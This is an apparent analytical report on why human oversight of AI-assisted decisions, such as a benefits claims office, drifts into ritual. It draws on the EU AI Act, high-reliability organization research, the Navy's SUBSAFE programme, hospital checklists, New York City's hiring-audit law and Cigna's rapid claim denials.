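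Under Article 26, police who use facial recognition to search recorded images for a particular suspect usually need approval for each use from a judge or comparable authority, in advance or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The rule shows that lawmakers were willing to require approval for each use when they considered the use dangerous enough, though requiring it for each benefit claim would be absurd.

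### Can a law make human oversight work?

Researchers disagree about whether the law should require human oversight. The legal scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms in 2022 and argued that people cannot do the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before they use an algorithm.

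Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that an overseer's mere presence can create an illusion of control, and add that such an overseer can become a scapegoat for other people's decisions. But they think oversight can reduce harm if an organization designs it deliberately, and their framework divides it into three layers.

Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, as when a reviewer overturns a wrong refusal. Systemic oversight covers results across many cases and leads to changes in the AI system, the task, the staff or the organization. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The same person can work in more than one of these layers, and a reviewer who cannot solve a problem alone should be able to pass it to someone in another layer.

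The benefits office has 20 people in the real-time layer and nobody in the systemic one. A reviewer who sees a few hundred drafts a week cannot tell that the office's overall catch rate has fallen. The Act's competence requirement mainly helps individual reviewers. Its monitoring duty comes closest to systemic oversight, but it covers the AI system rather than the reviewers. An organization can fill this gap by making its independent challenger responsible for how the reviewers perform as a group.

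Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in showed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template can expose gaps in an oversight plan. The researchers did not test whether organizations that fill it in make fewer harmful decisions, and they acknowledge that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test.

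The experiments on people working with AI support Green's doubts, because adding a person often made an accurate system's decisions worse. Oversight could still work in a particular office, but the AI Act lets a deployer appoint trained reviewers without proving that they catch errors. The Act therefore falls well short of Green's proposal.

### Guidance and enforcement in late 2026

The effect of these duties depends heavily on how the Commission explains them. The 2026 amendments require it to cover Article 26 in guidelines. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on deployers' obligations among the Commission's plans for 2026. If that guidance describes a measured catch rate as normal evidence of competent oversight, inspectors would have a firmer basis for requesting one. But guidance does not bind the courts, and technical standards will probably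 help less, because they mostly cover how providers should build a compliant product.

National authorities will supervise most deployers. The Commission's AI Office supervises a deployer only in limited cases, such as when a company uses a system that it built on its own general-purpose model. Several countries were late in setting up their authorities. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* that market surveillance was on the agenda at the September meeting of the AI Board, a body of national representatives. Uuk reported that countries compared their early experiences at the Board's November meeting.

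Fines for breaking Article 26 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. This maximum does not cover breaches of Article 27, so national law largely determines the penalty for a missing impact assessment. Each country also decides whether it can fine public authorities. In some countries, the benefits office might face an order to correct its practice but no fine.

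### Was the delay justified?

The European Union says it delayed the rules mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. Applying the rules as scheduled would have raised costs for companies that did not yet know how to comply. Deployers would also have had to follow instructions that providers had written without finished standards.

Legislators set fixed dates for the delayed high-risk rules to start, instead of linking the start to the availability of standards as the Commission had proposed. Paul Weiss notes that this gives businesses more certainty, although the rules will now apply even if the standards are still not ready.

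These reasons for delay are more convincing for providers' duties than for deployers'. A benefits office does not need a European standard to keep its logs, train its reviewers or tell claimants that it uses AI. The EU could have postponed the technical requirements and kept the original date for simple duties like these, although it would have needed another way to define which systems those duties covered.

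An organization can also drift a long way in sixteen months. The claims office went from 60 to 130 wrong decisions a week in less than five months. By December 2027, a deployer may have moved its spare staff to other work and have nobody left who remembers how reviewers used to check files. The exemption for older systems makes this worse, because a company that installs a system before the deadline may avoid the main duties altogether. Despite the delay, a deployer can measure its catch rate now, while it can still compare later practice with the original.

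## What do high-reliability organizations show about these practices in combination?

A deployer that wanted to do more than the AI Act requires could test its reviewers, schedule work without the AI, appoint an independent challenger and put end dates on its permissions. Most of the evidence concerns one of these practices at a time. High-reliability organizations combine several of them, some for decades, so their records may show whether the combination prevents drift.

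### Where the idea came from

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that could easily have had a disaster but had not. They chose the US Navy's aircraft carriers, the FAA's air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*.

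The aircraft carriers were the most puzzling of the three, since almost the entire crew changed every 40 months or so and many sailors were about 20 years old. But Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts concluded in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) that this turnover helped, because nearly everyone aboard was always teaching or learning a job. They thought stable, unchallenging work made people complacent, and reviewing AI drafts is often like that. Even the most junior person on the flight deck had a duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking a superior, and nobody punished sailors who turned out to be wrong.

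The researchers also followed one carrier for which the Navy had cut pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, and the risks to people and equipment were "visibly higher". This is the researchers' judgement, not an accident count, but it is a rare case in which they saw what happened when the Navy reduced one of the practices.

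Karl Weick, who soon joined the project, and Kathleen Sutcliffe later condensed the findings into five principles.

| Principle | Meaning | In the claims office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat a near miss as a warning, not as proof that the defences work | Report a wrong refusal that a colleague happened to stop |
| Reluctance to simplify | Distrust the first easy explanation | Ask whether a falling override rate means better drafts or weaker review |
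| Sensitivity to operations | Know how people are doing the work today | Check how often reviewers open the file |
| Commitment to resilience | Prepare for failures that nobody predicted | Practise deciding claims without the AI |
| Deference to expertise | Let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank | Let a reviewer hold a doubtful refusal |

### What the critics say

After studying the Three Mile Island accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have accidents no matter how well people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw (interactive complexity), and trouble spreads before anyone can understand it (tight coupling). Adding safeguards makes such a system more complex and can create new ways to fail.

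The political scientist Scott Sagan tested normal accident theory and high reliability theory on the US nuclear arsenal and found many near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear on the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned that alarm into an order to launch nuclear-armed fighters, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) observe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that near misses like Sagan's fit either theory, because a reader can take them as proof of luck or of good defences.

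Leveson and colleagues mainly criticize the Berkeley research for choosing organizations because they were successful. Aircraft carriers may seldom have disasters because they train constantly, but organizations that did have disasters may have trained just as much. Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still selects its cases this way. She also acknowledges a frequent criticism, which the sociologist Andrew Hopkins made in 2007, that researchers do not agree on what a high-reliability organization is. Hopkins also criticizes Perrow's rival theory, writing in *Issues in safety science* that it fails to explain any real accident.

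An early definition counted an organization as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but had not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that almost any hazardous business still in operation would meet this definition. It proposes comparing accident rates instead, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is relatively dangerous.

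The organizations in the Berkeley studies also had advantages that most firms lack. They understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. The researchers observed carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. Leveson and colleagues add that a junior sailor can safely abort a landing because the aircraft flies around again over an empty sea. At busy airports, pilots who aborted landings have come too close to aircraft taking off from another runway. A claims reviewer's power to stop decisions is similarly limited, because holding a refusal for a day does little harm but holding a payment may leave a family in a hotel they can't afford.

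Their last objection is to the word "reliability", because people can do exactly what their procedures require and still cause an accident together. In month 5 of the claims office example, every reviewer may be reliably following the rule to read only the summary.

### A programme built to resist drift

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a better test of these practices than the original Berkeley cases because the Navy designed it to keep standards from slipping. The Navy created it after the USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard.

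Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress what the Navy thinks happened to the submarine Thresher. It had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, stopping there to avoid delaying the vessel. Of the joints tested, 14% were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. It went to sea despite the high failure rate in the sample. One or more joints probably burst, and the spray short-circuited electrical equipment and shut down the reactor. The system that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks then froze up.

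The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. Its design has several parts that an organization could copy.

- **A narrow purpose.** The programme covers only whether a submarine keeps the sea out and can surface if it floods. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor.
- **Separate powers.** One office manages cost and schedule, another sets the technical requirements and approves any exception, and a third runs the audits. Each can stop a submarine's certification until the others resolve its concern.
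- **Objective quality evidence.** Workers record each weld, test and repair and sign for it. Without the record, the Navy does not certify the work, however well someone did it. It keeps the records for the life of the submarine.
- **Repeated audits.** Auditors examine each submarine after construction and major maintenance, and periodically examine the organizations that do the work, including headquarters.
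- **Yearly training on past losses.** Staff watch a video about the Thresher and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The rules can be this strict because their purpose is narrow. A claims office could require a signed record for every refusal above €2,000, though not for every sentence in every letter. Anyone who opens up a certified part of a submarine must also document the work and restore the part to its certified condition. A claims office could do the equivalent by suspending approval of its review procedure after each change and testing the catch rate before resuming.

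### What the record proves

Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. At the earlier rate, it would have lost about 13.

That comparison overstates the improvement, because only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War. At the postwar rate of three losses in about 18 years, the Navy could have expected six or seven in the following 40. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, the chance of one loss or none would have been about 1%, so luck is an unlikely explanation for the decline. But submarine design, navigation and crew training also changed, and the Navy had no comparable fleet without SUBSAFE. The record shows that a large organization can sustain these practices for decades while its losses stay very low, but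 not how much of the improvement came from SUBSAFE or from which part of it.

The record also provides little evidence about dangers outside the programme's scope. In 2005 the USS San Francisco struck an undersea mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the submarine surfaced and returned to port, the kind of recovery SUBSAFE exists to protect. The programme had no role in preventing the navigation errors that led to the collision. In 2012 a shipyard worker set fire to the USS Miami, and the Navy later scrapped it.

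SUBSAFE drifted after about 20 years. Sullivan describes a review in the mid-1980s that found "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". Staff had begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy ordered an evaluation of the programme in 1984 and set up an independent safety and quality office in 1985, whose audits helped to expose the decline. The loss of Challenger in January 1986 added urgency. So even a programme created in response to a disaster, with signed evidence and regular audits, needed someone to re-examine the programme itself. In 2003, Sullivan worried that staff cuts would leave too few engineers to oversee the work.

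### The forged steel tests

From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, who ran the metallurgy laboratory at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness tests on steel for submarine hulls. Her plea agreement covered at least 240 batches, about half the steel the foundry made for the Navy, according to Fox News' *Metallurgist Elaine Thomas pleads guilty to fraud after falsifying steel-test results*. The Department of Justice's *Former lab director sentenced to prison for falsifying results of steel testing* (2022) reports that the steel went into parts for 30 submarines and that a court sentenced her to 30 months in prison. She told investigators that she had passed the steel in some cases because she thought it was "stupid" to test it at minus 100°F.

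The fraud was discovered when a laboratory employee noticed altered test cards, according to SteelOrbis' *Metallurgist pleads guilty to falsifying steel strength tests for US submarines*. The foundry's owner, Bradken, paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims. The Navy spent $14 million and 50,000 engineering hours assessing the parts (Fox News).

The reliability of objective evidence depends on the person who produces it. An auditor who checked whether each batch had a test record would have found one, just as the claims office's auditors found a sign-off on every file. Retesting a few samples would have revealed far more. If half the batches had false results and retesting always exposed them, retesting five random batches would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one false result. For AI-assisted work, the equivalent of a retest is a blind decision on a randomly chosen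 claim.

Submarines went to sea for decades with steel that had failed its tests. There was no allegation that any hull failed because of the steel, and the designers' safety margin had probably hidden the problem. The submarines' safe return appeared to confirm that the checks were working, which makes SUBSAFE's clean record weaker evidence that they were.

### When waivers became routine

The Navy's surface ships in Japan had requirements too, but little happened when crews missed them. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, killing seven sailors. In August the destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, killing ten.

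Crews had to renew certifications in skills such as seamanship and air defence. The GAO testified in September 2017 that 37% of the certifications for cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June, more than five times the share it had reported in 2015. Over two thirds of those had been expired for at least five months. In 2015 the GAO had also warned that these ships had no dedicated training periods, so crews trained whenever operations left them time.

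A ship with an expired certification could still sail if commanders approved a plan to reduce the risk. The Navy's comprehensive review, published that autumn, found that such plans had become common and that a "can-do" culture made it hard to turn down missions. A second review, ordered by the Secretary of the Navy, used Vaughan's idea and described a normalization of deviation. Each waiver had a reason, such as an urgent mission, but together the waivers took away time crews would have spent training.

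Expired certifications did not by themselves cause the collisions. On the McCain, sailors accidentally moved steering control to another station and believed they had lost it. Some of those at the controls had come from a ship with a different steering system and had not trained properly on the McCain's. A current certificate might not have revealed that gap in training, but more practice on the McCain's equipment probably would have helped.

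The contrast between the two fleets is useful because they belonged to the same navy and shared its military discipline. A submarine with missing evidence was not certified, and any exception needed approval from an engineer who wasn't responsible for the schedule. Surface ships usually sailed even when a certification was missing, and the officers who approved their plans were under pressure to supply ships for missions. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules, because the fleets had very different workloads and losing a submarine frightened people more than an out-of-date training record did.

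After the collisions, the Navy cancelled existing waivers and required more senior approval for new ones. The GAO later found that these changes were not enough. In 2019 it reported that the Navy had added ship-handling training for officers but lacked a full plan to evaluate whether the training worked. In 2021 it reported that crews were still understaffed and that only 14% of surveyed officers got enough sleep. A claims office could make the same mistake by replacing a loose rule with a strict one without addressing the backlog.

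### High-reliability programmes in hospitals

Hospitals have tried to adopt the five principles. Their attempts test the principles more directly than watching organizations that already had them. A typical programme trains staff to prevent errors, coaches managers, investigates the causes of failures and encourages reporting.

In 2019 the VA Evidence Synthesis Program reviewed seven articles on the effects of high-reliability programmes in hospitals. Serious safety events fell by 55% to 100% after the four most comprehensive programmes began. None of the studies compared these hospitals with others over the same period, so the reviewers could not tell whether the programmes had caused the fall. They rated the strength of the evidence as low. The programmes were also expensive. One children's hospital increased its quality-improvement staff from 8 to 33 in five years and their budget from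 $690,000 to $3.3 million.

The evidence has improved only a little since then. Morales, Hilton and colleagues (2026), in *High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff*, searched for studies published between 2016 and 2025 and found 11 that qualified. In one, serious safety events at 32 children's hospitals fell by 32% over three years, but again there was no comparison group. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (2022) describes a three-year pilot at one VA hospital. Reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients and near misses with serious potential fell from 104 to 42, but serious events did not change significantly in number. Morales and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that the pilot reduced serious events, which contradicts their own table.

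Only one of the 11 studies had comparison sites. In *Implementation of a High-Reliability Organization Framework*, Sawyer, Thiyarajan and colleagues (2024) compared 18 VA facilities that began the programme in 2019 with the other 121. Staff at the first 18 reported more events, and their survey scores on just culture and openness improved more. Adverse events rose slightly at those 18, perhaps because staff were reporting more of them, and fell at the others. The two groups did not differ significantly in serious safety events.

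This result is weaker evidence than it looks, whether for or against the programme. The VA chose the first 18 facilities because they seemed ready, which should have favoured the programme. But the other facilities started it in 2020 and 2021, so the study was soon comparing early adopters with late ones. Serious events are also rare, so the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in them.

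Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, examined whether hospitals that had adopted more high-reliability practices harmed fewer patients. At 25 children's hospitals, the overall score for high-reliability practice had no significant association with serious harm, but the score for safety culture did. Because the hospitals were surveyed only once, a good culture could as easily be a result of low harm as its cause.

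### Grading the evidence

An experiment can show that a practice causes an improvement, though often in a short, artificial task. A long operating record shows that real organizations can keep a practice going, but other changes may explain the results. A case study shows how something failed or worked once. A practice supported only by argument may still be sensible, but nobody has observed its effect.

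| Practice | Best evidence behind it | What that evidence leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeded errors, to measure review | Long operating record, with scores that predict covert test results | Whether seeds resemble an AI system's real errors |
| Seeded errors, to improve review | Experiments, with mixed results | Whether gains last at low seeding rates |
| Manual work, to restore attention | Experiment | Whether the effect lasts beyond the session |
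| Manual work, to preserve skill | Observational studies of pilots and doctors | How much practice is enough |
| Independent challenge | Case studies, experiments on assigned critics and SUBSAFE's record | Which form of independence matters |
| Dissent channels | Case studies | How often they change a decision |
| Near-miss reporting | Long operating record in aviation | How many accidents it prevents |
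| Expiring permissions | Long record of state sunset laws, with mixed results, and the 2017 collisions as a failure | Whether managers will let a useful system lapse |
| The AI Act's main duties on deployers | Argument | Everything, until the duties apply |
| Several practices together | SUBSAFE's record, and one controlled comparison in hospitals | Which parts are necessary, and whether they reduce serious harm |

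Hardly any of this evidence comes from offices where people review AI drafts. The grades therefore reflect how well researchers have tested each practice in some setting, and a highly graded practice may still work badly in a claims office. Seeding known errors transfers more easily than most of the other practices, because measuring whether someone catches them requires few assumptions about the organization. Near-miss reporting depends much more on whether people trust the promise that they won't be punished.

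### What an ordinary AI user has in common with a submarine fleet

Like the Navy, an organization that uses AI depends on people repeating a check that usually finds nothing. Even on a much smaller budget, it can follow the Navy in separating the person who grants an exception from the person who benefits from it, keeping evidence of what people did, and retesting a sample.

AI deployers lack other conditions that the Navy's submarine programme has. The programme has authority over design, construction, maintenance and operation, and its basic requirements have stayed in place for decades, whereas a deployer depends on its vendor for both the design and the updates. Everyone aboard a submarine also has a personal interest in keeping water out, and in Sullivan's account, designers and senior managers routinely go along on the sea trials. A claims manager doesn't share the customer's risk in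 this way. A deployer could have staff read or hear from customers whom the office wrongly refused, as a modest equivalent of the yearly recording of a collapsing hull, but this won't create the same fear.

Many AI users have the advantage that their work is, in Perrow's terms, loosely coupled. A claims office, for example, can let a claim wait overnight while someone checks it. The office would lose much of this protection if it let an AI agent approve a claim, send the money and update the customer's record within a few seconds.

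Errors in AI-assisted work are also common enough to study, unlike submarine losses. The Navy had to wait decades to learn whether its losses had fallen, and it could hardly withhold SUBSAFE from half the fleet for comparison. The claims office could introduce a new practice for ten reviewers and compare them with the other ten. If the practice raised the catch rate from 70% to 80%, and each group received 50 seeded errors a week, the office would have about an 80% chance of detecting the improvement within six weeks. One group may already be better at catching errors, so the office should first check that the two groups' catch rates are similar.

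## Why do safeguards turn into ritual, and what slows it?

A safeguard that raises the catch rate in a six-week trial can stop working once it becomes routine. In ritual compliance, people still perform the safeguard's visible steps, but the steps no longer have the effect that justified them. This is harder to notice than an abandoned safeguard because the records stay complete, as they did in the claims office, where every file had a sign-off.

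### How the form outlives the effect

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations adopt many formal structures to look legitimate to regulators, funders and the public. When a structure gets in the way of the work, managers keep it for show and let the work go on as before, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap, and trust that colleagues are acting in good faith.

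In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. Policy–practice decoupling occurs when staff don't follow a rule, such as when a reviewer records a file as read without opening it. In means–ends decoupling, they follow the rule but this does little to achieve its purpose, such as when a reviewer opens every file but has no time to read it. Bromley and Powell thought means–ends decoupling was becoming more common because outside monitoring makes rules harder to ignore. Stricter enforcement may therefore make reviewers open files without making them read the contents.

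Michael Power's 1997 book *The Audit Society* explains why audits often miss this. Auditors need something they can check at reasonable cost, so they tend to examine an organization's controls and records instead of the work itself. At the claims office, a database query can confirm 10,000 sign-offs in minutes, while deciding 50 claims again from scratch takes about 17 hours.

The safety researchers Drew Rae and David Provan distinguish safety work, the activities done in the name of safety, from the safety of work, which is whether people get hurt. They and their colleagues gave the name "safety clutter" to tasks that pile up without making work safer. Managers can easily justify a new check after an accident, but whoever removes one risks being blamed for the next accident. If the claims office required three 30-second forms within each four-minute review, reviewers would have two and a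 half minutes left for the claim.

A measure can also lose its meaning once it becomes a target, a problem named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In the 2000s, English hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours, and departures clustered just before the limit. Even so, Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated that the target cut deaths within 30 days by about 14% among the patients it affected. A distorted measure can therefore still be useful, but managers can no longer assume that it reflects performance accurately.

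Finally, budget pressure encourages organizations to cut any check that finds nothing. Suppose a monthly audit uncovers a serious problem once every two years on average. It has a 61% chance of finding nothing in a given year and a 37% chance of finding nothing in two years. A finance director could easily take two years without findings as proof that the audit wastes money. Auditors who had stopped looking properly would also report nothing, so the organization should plant a problem for them to find before it decides whether to cut the audit.

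### The surgical checklist

The best-known comparison between a safeguard in a study and the same safeguard under a mandate comes from surgery. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist has the surgical team pause at three points to confirm details such as the patient's identity and whether they have had antibiotics. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported on 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in eight countries. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

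Ontario then pressed all its hospitals to adopt a checklist, and from 2010 they had to report publicly how often they used it. Nearly all reported very high rates. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and after each adopted the checklist. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which was not statistically significant, and complications fell from 3.86% to 3.82%. The confidence interval included a reduction in deaths of up to a fifth, but nothing close to the halving in the 2009 study.

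Ritual is one explanation. Lucian Leape, who wrote the editorial published with the Ontario study, thought that many teams had probably not really used the checklist. Observation elsewhere makes this plausible. Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a US children's hospital that reported 100% compliance. No team completed all 13 items before the incision, and the average was 4.

But Ontario's hospitals had low death rates to begin with, and many probably already did most of the steps on the checklist. Three months may have been too short for teams to change how they worked. The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no comparison group and staff knew researchers were watching. In a later programme in South Carolina, deaths fell at the 14 hospitals that completed a long process of training and local adaptation, but not at the others. This suggests that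 careful introduction matters, although the hospitals that finished may have been improving anyway.

Double-checking of medicines shows the same gap between a rule and what people do. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed nurses giving medicines at an Australian children's hospital. A second nurse was supposed to check 3,563 of the doses independently, but did so for only 36 (1%). For 93% of these doses, the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, and these checks were not associated with fewer errors than a single check. A person who reviews an AI system's draft also always sees the answer before checking it.

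### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 shows how a legal safeguard can begin as little more than paperwork. The law covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such a tool must have an independent auditor compare, each year, how the tool treats candidates of different sexes and races. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

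The audits report impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used tools the law covers, and each employer largely decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers coined "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is breaking the law.

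Of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports, only nine were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers all 116 audits the team could find up to early November 2024, some of them published in the same report. 53% of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers weren't publishing only flattering results. The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. Some auditors used software to generate random scores for imaginary applicants, which can't show how the tool treats real ones. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing. One auditor passed tools even when this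 information was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the team found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Employers also appeared to follow the yearly requirement inconsistently. The researchers could find a 2024 report to follow only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. Some of the new reports appeared to use data from the same period as the old ones, and some replaced the old report at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

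The city's checks were also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. City staff had a formal workbook for these reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but they used neither.

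Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. The department declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the problems the Comptroller had identified. They write for a firm that sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement. The refusals still matter more than the promises, because applicants who don't know that a tool screened them are unlikely to complain.

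The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), advice to clients from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. The department does not yet seem to be enforcing the hiring law much more strictly. In *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, Cunningham and Witt (2026) warned employers in August that enforcement could tighten quickly if the department carried out the recommendations.

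### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Human review can become a formality too. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how the US health insurer Cigna handled some claims. Its software, PxDx, compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. When a claim didn't match the list, the software passed it to a company doctor for denial. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds.

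Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied about 60,000 in a month. A former company doctor said they signed denials in batches of 50 without opening the patients' files. At that rate, 300,000 denials take 100 hours, compared with 20,000 hours at the claims office's original four minutes each.

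Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the process sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that because review took place after treatment, nobody went without care. It later described PxDx as simple sorting software that did not use AI. Cigna's reply is partly reasonable, since a doctor may add little to a comparison of two codes. But it doesn't explain how a doctor could exercise medical judgement in about a second, and a patient whose claim Cigna refused could still receive the bill. If the comparison needed no doctor, the doctor's signature served mainly to satisfy the rule.

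### Do oversight rules legitimize bad systems?

Ben Green doubts that people can catch an algorithm's errors, and Cigna's process illustrates his further argument that requiring them to try makes flawed systems easier to adopt. An agency can answer complaints about accuracy by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and a vendor can say that its product only gives advice. When something goes wrong, both can blame the official. Green would therefore have agencies submit evidence for the algorithm and its oversight to public review before using the system.

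The legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price pointed out in 2023 that a person in the loop may be there not only to correct errors but also to explain a decision, slow it down, treat someone with dignity or take responsibility. A reviewer who improves accuracy very little might still do one of these jobs well, which is a good reason to write down which job a reviewer has. But this doesn't justify a doctor signing 50 denials at once, because that doctor does none of these jobs.

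Other critics accept most of Green's diagnosis but think better design could make oversight work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues proposed in 2024 that effective overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the situation, control over their own attention and the right intentions. Johann Laux would build distrust into oversight, for example by limiting overseers' terms and having them justify their decisions to others. Neither Laux nor Sterz's team reports a field test.

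The disagreement depends largely on how often an oversight rule leads an organization to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. Green argues that this happens and gives examples, but nobody has measured how often. A weak rule may be worse than none if the effect is common. If it is rare, the rule mostly wastes reviewers' time, and legislators can strengthen it.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is officially in charge but can't, in practice, judge independently. The reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or any incentive to object. They want organizations to set a minimum review time for safety-critical decisions, give reviewers the original evidence and agree in advance on what failure rate would stop the system. They also suggest tracking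 how long reviews take on average, what share of seeded errors reviewers catch, and how often reviewers override or escalate.

The paper is a perspective piece with no new data. Its indicators would have exposed the Cigna process immediately, but an organization that turned them into targets could defeat them. For example, software that disabled the approval button for two minutes would raise the average review time even if reviewers spent those minutes looking at their phones.

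### Five remedies and how they decay

**Unannounced tests.** People often behave differently when they know an inspector is present. US hospitals receive accreditation inspections without notice, and Michael Barnett and colleagues compared patients admitted during inspection weeks with those admitted in the weeks before and after. The 30-day death rate was 7.03% for patients admitted during inspections and 7.21% for the others. This small difference suggests that staff took more care once the inspectors arrived but did not keep it up. A surprise visit therefore measures normal work only in its first hours, but a test that nobody recognizes can measure it all year.

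Covert tests can reveal failures that routine scores miss. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. But word of a test can easily leak. In 2006 an email from within the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, warned airport staff about covert testing and described the testers. An office should tell as few people as possible when a test will take place, and treat an unusually good result as a possible sign of a leak.

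**Measuring results instead of completion.** Ontario's hospitals reported near-perfect completion of surgical safety checklists, but only the deaths and complications showed how little had changed. Laws on AI in hiring also differ in whether they address completion or results. New York City requires an audit but sets no limit on the result. Cunningham and Witt explain that in Illinois, using AI that has a discriminatory effect in employment decisions has been a civil rights violation since January 2026. An employer there can't defend itself merely by having completed an audit. It is too early to know whether the Illinois law reduces discrimination.

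People falsify results as well as paperwork. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year, and found more cheating when the stakes rose. A results measure stays reliable longer if the people being evaluated don't collect the data, which is another reason to have the independent challenger run the blind sample.

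**Removing a check when adding one.** In a 2018 article, Melinda Ashton described how Hawaii Pacific Health, a hospital group, asked staff to nominate pointless record-keeping. Nurses had been clicking a box to confirm that they had looked in on each patient every hour. Removing the click saved about 1,700 nursing hours a month at four hospitals. The article doesn't show that patients became safer, but reviewers could use time saved this way to read files.

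A one-in, one-out rule can become a ritual if managers keep a stock of trivial forms to trade away. It can also lead them to drop a useful check that rarely finds anything. Limiting the time checks take works better than limiting their number, so the claims office could limit form-filling to 30 seconds per review. Before dropping a check, it could plant a few errors that only that check should catch and see whether it does.

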